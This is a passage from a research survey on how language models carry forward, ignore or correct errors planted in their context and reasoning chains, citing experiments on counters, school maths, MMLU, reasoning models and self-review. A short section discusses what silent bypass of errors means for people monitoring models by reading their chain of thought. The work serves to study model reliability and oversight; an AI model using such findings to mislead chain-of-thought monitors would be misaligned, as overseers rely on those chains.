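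Thinking also doesn't protect models from every kind of error in the context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem and wrong draft solutions, and told them to check each draft before writing a new solution. One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. On a set of harder puzzles, Qwen3-32B solved 78.5% with no draft, 43.4% with one wrong draft and 25.5% with two. Its new solutions also resembled the wrong draft more than the ones it wrote without a draft did. On competition mathematics, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about six points.

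On most tasks, the effect remained even when the models were told that the draft was wrong. All the numbers were in the prompt, so the models could have ignored the draft and started again. Cheng and colleagues' models had to examine the wrong work, whereas Qwen3 skipped the earlier turns when reasoning about the running total. Thinking may protect a model from earlier errors mainly when the model has no reason to look at them.

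### A counter that follows its own record

A simpler task separates carrying an error forward from making a new one. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B 400 short records one at a time, with thinking off. For each record, the model had to do a small sum, copy a few items and write how many records it had processed so far. Its replies stayed in the history.

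The counter made no mistakes in 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps, and it made none when Serval repeated the experiment on a second machine. Adding 1 is much easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total, so this doesn't contradict the results of Sinha and colleagues.

In a follow-up with 20 runs, Serval raised the counter by 10 in one of the model's replies, at or just after step 100. An edit at step 100 would make the record show 111 instead of 101, but the previous line would still show 100 and all the records would be there to count. In all 20 runs, the counter was still 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later.

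This is error propagation, not self-conditioning, because a model that counts from 111 to 112 has made no new mistake, and the step would be correct under turn accuracy. The history contained about 100 correct counts, so the result also shows that a model can ignore correct earlier steps as well as raw inputs.

In another set of 20 runs, a program put the line "last valid counter = N", where N was the true number, before every message after the error. All 20 counters became correct again, usually at the next step. The model could use the right value when the program supplied it, but didn't work it out from the records.

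Adding other text before each message made the counter fail. A block of irrelevant prose and invented codes made it fail in all 20 runs on both machines, and 5,072 of the 8,000 replies on one machine had a wrong count. A list of the codes the model had already seen also made it fail in all 20 runs, although every code on the list came from the raw inputs. Repeating raw inputs close to the answer isn't enough if the model doesn't use them to recalculate the value.

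Serval then tested whether reminders could protect the counter from the irrelevant block, in 20 runs of 200 steps per condition:

| Text added before each message | Runs with a counter error | Replies with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and the true count | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |

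A single reminder, given just after the first error, was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, four stayed correct to the end, four recovered but later failed again, one recovered only briefly, and five never recovered. The remaining run had too few steps left to judge. The irrelevant block still arrived at every step, so the model could lose a correct number again.

### The model's own errors and someone else's

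Sinha and colleagues, like Serval, wrote errors into the model's turns that the model hadn't made itself. Who wrote an error makes no direct difference to the network, because the same text with the same speaker markers produces the same calculation. But the model's own errors can differ from inserted ones in kind and in where they appear.

To test the effect of where it appears, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest case, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. Tsui measured the difference as a *blind spot*:

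blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user makes the error and 20% of the time when the error is in its own reply, the blind spot is 75%. Across 14 models that don't think before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The question was in the context in both cases, so the models had the same raw inputs and often the knowledge to correct the error, but they used that knowledge less when the error was in their own reply.

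Tsui traces this blind spot to training data. In several ordinary training sets, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that introduce a correction. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models showed little or none of it.

Tsui also changed the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B while keeping the text the same. Moving the states for an error in the model's reply towards those for an error in the user's message made both models correct more errors. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, likewise found a single direction in the internal states through which a yes-or-no answer in the model's turn affects its answer to the next question. Those questions were on topics such as whether chess is a sport, so it is unclear whether a running total works the same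 way.

But Tsui notes that the design behind the 64.5% can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. The model can easily start a new reply by correcting an error in the user's message, whereas to correct an error in its own reply, it has to break off partway through.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and made the model start a new reply whether the error was its own or the user's. Most of the difference between the two disappeared. On coding problems, wrong solutions in the model's five previous turns lowered accuracy by 36% on average, and a wrong suggestion from the user lowered it by 45%. On geometry problems, the drops were 37% and 39%. Errors from a user therefore aren't always easier to reject, though the comparison isn't exact. The coding test compared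 five mistakes by the model with one by the user, and the user also said they believed the wrong answer, which may have pushed the model to agree.

Wu and colleagues found that small models corrected artificial errors much more often than natural ones. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the models as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. They may not have known the right answers for the rest, in which case attributing the errors to a user wouldn't help.

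Nam and colleagues found the same limit when they trained small models on conversations containing planted wrong answers. The training made the models much better at ignoring such answers, but it didn't reliably help them correct their own mistakes over several attempts.

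## Planted errors in ordinary language models: ignored, corrected or followed

A model has to add up all the earlier numbers again to correct a wrong running total. An error in a school word problem is easier to correct, since one multiplication may be enough to replace the wrong value. Language models recover from many planted errors in such problems. They recover less often when the wrong value has already appeared twice, or when they probably couldn't have worked out the right answer on their own.

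### Early tests with GPT-4

Yee and colleagues took their method from an experiment that Leo Gao published in April 2023. Gao changed one number in GPT-4's reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model write the rest again. GPT-4 often still reached the right answer. Yee and colleagues changed most numbers by one to three, and checked by hand that a model following the error would get the final answer wrong. The table shows how often GPT-4 recovered on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on three similar sets:

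| Planted error | GSM8K | Other three sets |
|---|---|---|
| A number that had already appeared correctly | 95% | 97–99% |
| A newly calculated result | 79% | 74–78% |
| A newly calculated result and its repetition | 26% | 33–54% |

The question stayed in the context in all three cases, so access to the original inputs wasn't enough to guarantee a correction. GPT-4 usually recalculated the result, but once the wrong result had appeared twice, its recovery rate on GSM8K fell by two thirds. This drop doesn't fit the constant chance of repair in Miranda's two-state model.

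The models recovered more often when there were clearer signs of an error. On GSM8K, Yee and colleagues compared errors that added 1 to a result with errors that added 101. The larger error raised GPT-4's recovery rate from 79% to 98%, Claude 3 Opus's from 68% to 90% and Llama 3 70B's from 32% to 79%.

Claude 3 Opus also recovered more often, in 99% of cases instead of 70%, when the researchers replaced ten random characters in the text before the planted number. These typing errors contained no information about the right number, so Claude must have been able to work out nearly all of these values, including most of those where it followed the error in clean text.

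In many of these recoveries, the text doesn't show the model correcting the error. Yee and colleagues call a recovery "faithful" if the model comments on the error, redoes the calculation or simply states the right value straight afterwards. On GSM8K, 52% of GPT-4's responses were faithful recoveries, compared with 3% of Claude 3 Opus's, although Claude reached the right answer in 70% of cases.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ran a similar test on 13 mostly newer models with 100 GSM8K problems. Each model completed a partial solution that was either correct or contained a wrong result. The wrong result lowered accuracy from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B and from 96% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell only from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did not fall. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash called the planted number a typo and corrected it, while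 Mistral Large recalculated it without saying which value was wrong.

### Seven ways to change a step

Jia and Mu ran a much larger experiment to find out when a model follows its written reasoning. They took questions from GSM8K, the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Their main model was Google's Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters. They kept the 7,691 questions that it answered correctly in at least three steps, and changed one step in each chain of reasoning, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.

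On GSM8K, they made two kinds of numerical change:

- They changed a number. For example, "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" became "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12".
- They swapped an operator, such as a plus for a minus.

On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, they made five kinds of change to the text:

- They asserted a wrong answer with confidence ("The answer is clearly B").
- They ruled out the right answer.
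- They reversed a conclusion.
- They inserted a misleading analogy.
- They denied a factual premise.

This gave 21,238 continuations that they could label:

| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Silent bypass | Explicit correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

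The less accurate Gemma was on a set of questions, the more often it followed the planted error. Jia and Mu conclude that a chain of thought is "decorative" on easy tasks and "load-bearing" on hard ones.

The 3.9% for GSM8K is surprisingly low compared with the results of the other studies. When Yee and colleagues added 1 to a calculated result in GSM8K, Llama 3 70B, a much larger model than Gemma, failed to recover 68% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B propagated 12.4% of Jia and Mu's numerical errors but lost 35 points in the test by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal.

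The kinds of error probably explain much of the difference. More than three quarters of the changes to GSM8K chains were operator swaps, and Gemma propagated only 2.6% of those, compared with 8.6% of the changed numbers. If a swap turns "5 + 3 = 8" into "5 − 3 = 8", the result is still correct, so a model can safely build on it. In the apple example, the changed number comes from the question, so it resembles the errors that GPT-4 recovered from 95% of the time.

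Some planted errors also could not affect the final answer. In one of Jia and Mu's examples, the planted step gives the value of "not True" as true, and the model has to evaluate "not True and False". The answer is false with either value. Gemma used the right value here, but a model that had followed the error would also have counted as recovering. Yee and colleagues removed such cases by hand.

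### Difficulty or the type of change

Jia and Mu had made numerical changes only on the easiest questions, so the low propagation on GSM8K could have come from the type of change. To separate the two, they rewrote the five text changes to assert wrong numbers and tried them on GSM8K. They also made numerical changes to a BIG-Bench Hard task called multistep arithmetic, where the model evaluates long expressions. Gemma propagated the errors at these rates:

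| Type of change | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The type of change made little difference on GSM8K, but the same numerical changes were 16 times as likely to propagate on the harder arithmetic. The size of a numerical change had almost no effect. Whether Jia and Mu added 1 to a number, doubled it, or doubled it and added 3, propagation stayed between 5.9% and 8.6% on GSM8K and between 64.5% and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic. This doesn't contradict the result for errors of 101, because those stand out far more in a school problem than a doubled number does.

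In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of change for 0.8%. These figures exaggerate how much more difficulty matters. On multistep arithmetic, the type of change made a difference of 46 percentage points, and text changes propagated less often there than on MMLU. A model can skip a sentence that asserts a wrong answer, but it has to continue from a wrong number in the middle of a sum. Jia and Mu acknowledge that the hardest level in the regression contained only numerical changes, so the regression couldn't separate the two effects there. Numerical changes made up only about 14% of continuations, which also limited how much variation the type of change could explain.

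Numerical changes also propagated infrequently on some hard tasks. The rates were 18.9% for evaluating logical expressions and 16.2% for counting objects, slightly lower than for text changes. Jia and Mu suggest that a changed number does damage only if the task is arithmetic.

The comparison between MMLU subjects is cleaner because they share the same format and the same five changes. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, to 53.7% in global facts. In college mathematics, where Gemma's accuracy was 36%, propagation was 52.2%. Propagation was generally higher in subjects with lower accuracy, but clinical knowledge had both lower accuracy and lower propagation than high-school macroeconomics. Some of the hardest subjects also had fewer than 100 continuations.

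Lucky guesses may account for part of this pattern. Each MMLU question has four options. Suppose Gemma knows the answer to a share k of the college mathematics questions and guesses at random on the rest. Then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.36

which makes k about 0.15. Gemma would then have guessed on nearly 60% of the questions it got right, compared with under 3% in high-school psychology. After a lucky guess, the model can't recover by going back to the question, because it couldn't work out the answer from the question in the first place. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their measure of difficulty also reflects the model's competence.

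### Early and late errors

Gemma propagated 33.5% of the errors planted a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4% of those planted halfway and 22.5% of those planted three quarters of the way through. The two-state model predicts the opposite trend. Late errors may propagate less often because the correct steps before them have already determined most of the answer.

Chain length complicates this comparison. The propagation rate rose from 19.7% when one or two steps remained to 41.0% when nine or more did. Among chains with three or four steps left, it was 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones, so late errors no longer propagated less often than early ones. Jia and Mu attribute this mainly to short chains from BIG-Bench Hard, where propagation was high anyway.

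### Llama and a model trained on reasoning

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that learned from the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the propagation rate, with the accuracy before the change in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
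| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek distillation | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Llama shows the same pattern as Gemma, with more propagation throughout. After text changes on GSM8K, it wrote nothing more in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it treated the assertion "the answer is X" as the end of the solution. Jia and Mu count this as propagation but leave it out of their main comparison.

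The DeepSeek model rarely followed a planted error, even where its accuracy was low. It was less accurate on GSM8K than Llama was on MMLU, yet its propagation rate was a twelfth of Llama's. It propagated errors least on MMLU, where it was most accurate, and most on BIG-Bench Hard, where it was least accurate. This contradicts Jia and Mu's statement that its rates don't follow its accuracy across question sets. Within each model, propagation rates were higher on question sets where accuracy was lower, but accuracy doesn't predict the differences between models.

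Jia and Mu attribute the low rates to a habit of checking learned through reinforcement learning. A simpler possibility is that the model copied the right values from its thinking passage. Jia and Mu changed steps in the solution that the model writes after this passage, so if the passage stayed in the context, the model already had a complete derivation to copy from. The DeepSeek results also rest on only 1,603 continuations, all from solutions with at least four steps.

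### Which labels hold

Jia and Mu used the language model Claude Haiku to separate bypass from correction, and its original instructions counted silent use of the right number as a correction. The two human annotators required some sign that the tested model had noticed the error. Their sample included 119 continuations labeled as corrections in the published data, and they read 86 of these as bypass.

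Claude Haiku agreed with the annotators most often, on 84% of the sample, when its instructions required an explicit correction. Under those instructions, 89.2% of the continuations that had not propagated the error were bypasses, so explicit corrections made up at most about 8% of all continuations, compared with 26.9% under the original instructions. Gemma therefore seldom commented on an error, even on MMLU.

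The propagation rates stayed the same under every version of the instructions, but only because Jia and Mu never asked the judge to reconsider those cases. The rates come mainly from a program that compared the final answer with the correct one, and it made mistakes on BIG-Bench Hard. The annotators checked 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations that the program had counted as propagation and found that 14 had reached the right answer. In most of those 14, the program had mistaken a stray letter "A" for the model's answer.

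If that error rate held for all of BIG-Bench Hard, propagation there would be about 25% instead of 40.9%, barely above the 22.3% for MMLU. The program made no such errors on MMLU in the annotators' small random sample, and Jia and Mu note that the whole-number answers of multistep arithmetic aren't susceptible to them. In that sample, the annotators counted 6 propagated errors out of 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, 4 out of 27 on MMLU and none out of 8 on GSM8K. The gap between GSM8K and the other two sets looks reliable, but the gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard may be small.

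### Reading the outcome and trying to change it

Jia and Mu also trained probes to predict the outcome from Gemma's internal states around the changed step. The best probe for bypass was right 79.4% of the time, about 12 points better than always guessing the most common outcome. The best probe for propagation reached 86.2%.

An earlier version of the probe appeared to sort 99.9% of continuations correctly into the three outcomes. Its labels came from simple rules, such as counting any "wait" or "actually" as a correction, but some of the planted sentences contained such words. The probe had mostly learned to recognise the type of change. With labels from the judge, accuracy fell to 75.0%. On 198 continuations labelled by a person, the bypass probe was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always answering "bypass".

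They then tried *steering*, adding a fixed list of numbers to the internal states while the model writes. The list came from a probe that separated propagated errors from the rest. None of 726 attempts turned a bypass into a wrong answer, and about 94% of the propagated errors stayed wrong, much as they did without steering. Random lists worked equally badly. Combining eight lists at the strongest setting changed the outcome for 14 of 57 propagated errors. Yuan also found that neither steering nor using a probe to choose the best of several attempts repaired wrong chains.

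Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had more success with models trained to reason at length, in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They averaged the internal states at the final answer over runs that had silently recovered from a planted error, then subtracted the same average taken over runs with a correct chain of reasoning. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's internal states raised its accuracy on GSM8K problems with a planted error from 77% to nearly 90%. Subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

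The attempts used different models and methods, so it is hard to say why only one worked. The words that Phan and colleagues' direction most strongly favours include "Wait", "However" and "Nope". Without any steering, Qwen3-4B often corrected planted errors explicitly, while Gemma hardly ever did, so steering may have encouraged something Qwen3-4B already did.

### What a bypass consists of

Jia and Mu explain the bypasses on GSM8K as arithmetic shortcuts, in which the model reaches the answer without consulting the changed step. But the model usually still needs other written steps to get there. When Mehrafarin and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to answer GSM8K problems without showing any steps, it got 8.7% right, compared with 84.6% when it wrote out its steps. In Jia and Mu's test, the same model recovered from 87.5% of planted errors on GSM8K. Even though they kept only problems it had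 solved, direct answers could explain at most about a sixth of these recoveries.

The model could have taken the information for those steps from the question or from its own correct steps before the change. Both stayed in the context, so the experiment doesn't show which it used. In the apple example, it could have found the 3 in the question or in a sentence it had written earlier.

Correct values in the chain seem to help. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also left a correct equation in place and added that the problem's author believed a wrong one. This lowered accuracy by an average of 3 points, while replacing the correct result with a wrong one lowered it by 18. For Gemma 3 4B, the drops were 7 and 56 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the added claims were often absurd, such as three quarters of 4,000 being −8,528.

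GPT-4's recoveries from newly calculated errors show that a model can also recover without a correct copy of the value. But it could have recalculated the value from earlier steps instead of from the question. Masking the question would help to separate these sources. Phan and colleagues did this with reasoning models and report that silent recoveries persisted, which suggests that at least some of them relied on the chain or on internal states.

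The transplants by Mehrafarin and colleagues could lead Llama to the right answer on 99.5% of problems, but this does not show that its internal states usually store that answer. The prompt that received the transplant still contained the question, and many successful transplants made the model write out a solution despite the instruction not to. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full solution and 10.8% of the time when it gave only a number.

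In one problem, a woman feeds each of her 3 cats 60 grams of food twice a day, and the model must work out how long 720 grams will last. The original chain left out the multiplication by the number of cats and gave 6 days. After Mehrafarin and colleagues transplanted the state at the word "need" from that chain, the model wrote 720 / (3 × 120) and answered 2 days. The transplanted state may have encoded the multiplication by 3, but the model could also read the 3 in the question.

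The locations that worked best also suggest that the transplant often just started the model reasoning. States taken from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, and states taken from the numbers going into a calculation only 13.2%. When the model had enough room to write, a state from a single location in the first quarter of the chain was enough to solve 80% of the problems, close to Llama's normal accuracy with a chain. The model had written little or none of the calculation by that point.

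When Mehrafarin and colleagues allowed fewer than 25 tokens, leaving the model no room to reason, states from the last quarter worked best. But the researchers had to search at least 50 combinations of position and layer to get that result. Some internal states may therefore contain the answer, though the 99.5% figure is mostly compatible with a model that solves the problem again from the raw inputs.

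### What it means for monitoring

Jia and Mu conclude that people who monitor a language model by reading its chain of thought may get false alarms on easy tasks, because the model ignores errors in the chain. On hard tasks, the errors affect the answer, and the monitor has to catch them before the model acts on them.

Despite the first point, a chain can still be useful to a monitor when bypass is common. Llama could ignore a wrong number in most GSM8K chains, but it solved few of the problems without writing a chain. The second point applies to any wrong step that enters a chain from outside, such as a faulty tool result.

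## Reasoning models that stop and doubt a step

In Jia and Mu's test, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 followed planted errors much less often than ordinary models did. Reasoning models like this one often write "wait" or "let me check" partway through their reasoning, and a model that doubts a step might go back to the question. Reasoning models recover from most planted errors, but the experiments don't establish that doubt causes the recovery, or that the model uses the question when it doubts.

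### Wrong steps in the model's own chain

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took each model's own correct solution, cut it off at one of five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and changed the text at the cut. The model then wrote the rest eight times. They used 600 problems from mathematics competitions, 231 from science and 326 from logic.

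They made seven kinds of change. Two were planted errors: a wrong next step and a false mathematical fact, both written by another model. The other five were a correct next step by that same model, a paraphrase of the chain so far, random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph, and the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic.

Von Recum and colleagues call a model majority-robust on a changed chain if at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer. Their charts show near-perfect majority robustness in most cases, with the smallest model doing worst. They don't print the majority scores behind those charts, but their tables give averages whose spreads fit the share of single continuations that were right. For mathematics, these include:

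| Model | Correct step at 10% | Wrong step at 10% | False fact at 10% | Correct step at 90% | Wrong step at 90% | False fact at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 96.2% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
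| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 98.3% |

Von Recum and colleagues conclude that early changes do more damage. The planted error explains little of this, because accuracy is also lower after an early correct step, and a wrong step lowers accuracy by at most 3.5 points compared with a correct one at the same position. A model cut off 10% of the way through has to write most of the solution again and can make new mistakes.

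The choice of problems also favours recovery. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had already solved, so that any failure would come from the change rather than the problem. The models could therefore nearly always work out the right value again. This means the high recovery rates don't extend to problems at the edge of a model's ability, where it makes most of its own errors.

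Some planted errors may also have been correct steps. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number n gives a result that is 12 less than nine times n. The paper's example of a wrong step is 500 + n = 9n − 12, which is correct and leads to the right answer, 64. Von Recum and colleagues checked whether their paraphrases kept the original meaning, but they don't report a similar check of the wrong steps.

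Repeated errors hurt smaller models more. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. As the number of wrong steps rose from one to five, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.1% for QwQ-32B, from 94.2% to 84.9% for the 7B model, and from 63.4% to 45.6% for the 1.5B model.

In another test, one model continued another's changed reasoning chain. QwQ-32B was majority-robust in 97.1% of cases when it continued the 1.5B model's chains. The 1.5B model reached 67.1% with QwQ-32B's chains and 65.3% with its own, so having a stronger model's earlier steps in the context helped it very little.

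### What the expressions of doubt do

To measure doubt, von Recum and colleagues had a language model mark which of the 20 sentences after each change treated the earlier reasoning as wrong or irrelevant. In unchanged chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose right after a planted error and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in chains that reached the right answer, which is only weak evidence that doubt helped.

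A model may also express doubt when nothing is wrong. After a correct step from the other model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on. This suggests that unfamiliar text can prompt the model to check a step, and that it uses the result to decide whether to keep the step.

Adding the word "Wait" after each change is a more direct test. On the logic problems, this raised majority robustness by only 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points after a wrong step or false fact, because most models already recovered from these errors and had little room to improve. The gain was 20.5 points when the change was the opening of an unrelated chain of thought, inserted at the 10% mark. Such an opening can leave more room to improve. In mathematics, for example, EXAONE-Deep-32B was right 99% of the time after an early wrong step but only 49% after an early unrelated opening.

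Paraphrasing, by contrast, reduced doubt. Only 6.8% of the sentences in the paraphrased chains and 7.6% of the sentences the models wrote next expressed doubt. When the paraphrase covered the first 10% of a mathematics solution, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reached the right answer 81.3% of the time, compared with 99.0% after an added correct step. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the paraphrase removed the signals a model uses to correct itself, so the model stopped too early.

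This is plausible, but a paraphrase contains no planted error, so the drop doesn't measure recovery from one. The new wording may also have moved the model towards a shorter style of solution that it handles less well. QwQ-32B's chains became 44% shorter on average after paraphrasing, yet it was still right 99.1% of the time after an early paraphrase. GPT-5.1 also judged that 7 of 100 mathematics paraphrases didn't match the original reasoning.

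How much longer the chains become depends on the change and the model. A Wikipedia paragraph made them more than 200% longer at every position, averaged over the nine models, although two models account for much of this. A wrong step made the chains 9% to 32% longer for eight of the models and 390% longer for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. But a correct step made Phi-4-reasoning-plus's chains 404% longer, so repairing an error can't explain the extra length.

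In ordinary reasoning chains, most checking after a first answer doesn't change that answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight reasoning models and marked every place where a model reached a possible final answer. More than 90% of the later passages confirmed the previous answer, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These passages took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

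Kang and colleagues start counting at the first complete answer, so their figures leave out steps that the model doubts and fixes before then. *Oops, Wait* (2026) makes a similar distinction between two uses of "wait". The word tends to introduce a change of direction before the probability of the right answer jumps, and a re-check afterwards. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) argues that such words can also keep a model repeating unnecessary checks.

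A model can also recover without expressing doubt. Phan and colleagues planted an arithmetic error at the start of the thinking passage. On school mathematics problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models ended their thinking with a wrong result but gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the error within the thinking passage in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected it there in 42.7% of cases, and in 81.9% on harder problems.

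The DeepSeek models rarely corrected their own wrong conclusions in this way. When Phan and colleagues left the chains unaltered, the 8B model's thinking ended in a wrong result on 17.5% of the school problems, and its final answer was right on only about one in nine of those. The comparison isn't exact, since a model tends to make its own errors on problems it finds hard.

### Finding an error and repairing it

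BIG-Bench Mistake tests only whether a model can find an error. The model reads a finished chain of reasoning and has to name the first wrong step. Von Recum and colleagues report these scores, among others:

| Model | Multistep arithmetic | Closing brackets | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.0% | 17.1% | 35.0% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 26.8% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.2% | 19.6% | 16.1% |
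| QwQ-32B | 90.3% | 66.7% | 53.2% |
| o3 | 91.0% | 88.7% | 64.3% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found the first wrong step in arithmetic about twice as often as GPT-4. Reasoning before the answer doesn't explain all of this improvement, because two versions of Qwen3-30B, one that writes out its reasoning first and one that doesn't, scored 76.4% and 76.0% on arithmetic. On word sorting, the version that reasons first scored 50.8% and the other scored 2.8%.

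A model that is poor at locating errors can still recover from them, since it can recalculate a value without knowing which line was wrong. Llama-Nemotron-8B found 26.8% of the first wrong steps in arithmetic, but on von Recum and colleagues' mathematics problems it reached the right answer at least 98.9% of the time after a wrong step. The tasks differ, so the two rates can't be compared precisely.

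Models can also notice a problem and fail to fix it. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which a picture stands for a word or phrase. For example, the letters M and A inside a large E give "M-A-in-E", or Maine. Models often noticed that their current answer didn't fit a clue, but in 33% to 67% of the reasoning chains where this happened, depending on the model, they made no effective revision. Qwen 3.7 Plus noticed such a conflict in 77.8% of its chains and then improved its reasoning in fewer than half of those.

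Reviewing a finished answer requires both abilities, and it can do harm if the model is bad at judging its own work. Suppose a share a of the first answers are right. The review replaces a share f of the right answers and a share h of the wrong ones, and each replacement is right with probability c. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)hc − af(1 − c)

With a = 0.8 and h = c = 0.5, the review corrects 5% of all answers. If it also replaces one in five right answers, it turns 8% of all answers from right to wrong, and accuracy falls by three percentage points. If it replaces only one in twenty, that share drops to 2%, and accuracy rises by three points.

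This helps explain why, in a 2023 study by Jie Huang and colleagues, language models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback often changed right answers to wrong ones. *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (2024) similarly shows, for a simplified task, that a transformer can improve its responses in context when its assessments of them are relatively accurate.

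Newer models do better, though not on every task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their answers without feedback. With results pooled across the models, accuracy or score rose on every benchmark. The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, where the model has to set each variable to true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. A model can check such an answer against the conditions in the question, so the original input is unusually useful for review.

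On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. On an expert-level exam, Mistral Large initially answered only 9.5% of questions correctly. During review it changed nearly two thirds of those correct answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose to 12.5%. Even a model that judges its answers poorly can improve its score when most of them start out wrong. Stav and colleagues didn't compare review with solving the problem a second time, so part of the benefit may come from the extra attempt.

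Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, used an answer key so that models retried only wrong answers and could not spoil right ones. The models wrote one step at a time. If the final answer was wrong, the model had to name its first wrong step, and a program deleted that step and everything after it before the model tried again. Results improved by 20% to 40%. The gains were smaller when the models wrote an ordinary chain of reasoning and had to quote the wrong passage, so clear boundaries between steps helped.

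Part of the improvement comes from the answer key, which ensures that right answers are kept and wrong ones are retried. When the models had to judge their own answers, the method still produced a net gain, but some older methods made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Deleting the wrong step also makes the task easier than in von Recum and colleagues' experiment, where the error stays in the context.

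### Whether doubt leads back to the question

Models sometimes do go back to the question when they express doubt. In the problem about the two-digit number, von Recum and colleagues inserted a false claim about multiplying by 9. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rejected it with "Wait, no, that's not quite right", restated the condition from the problem and began to set up the equation again.

The text alone doesn't show where the model got that condition. Its chain of thought began by restating the whole problem, including the 5, the 12 and the multiplication by nine, so it could have read the numbers from that restatement rather than from the original question. Von Recum and colleagues didn't test this by masking or changing the question.

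The silent recoveries that persisted when Phan and colleagues masked the question are also inconclusive. The planted errors were lines such as "3 + 4 = 6", which contain the numbers needed for the right result, so a model could recalculate 3 + 4 from the planted line without accessing the question or remembering an earlier correct value.

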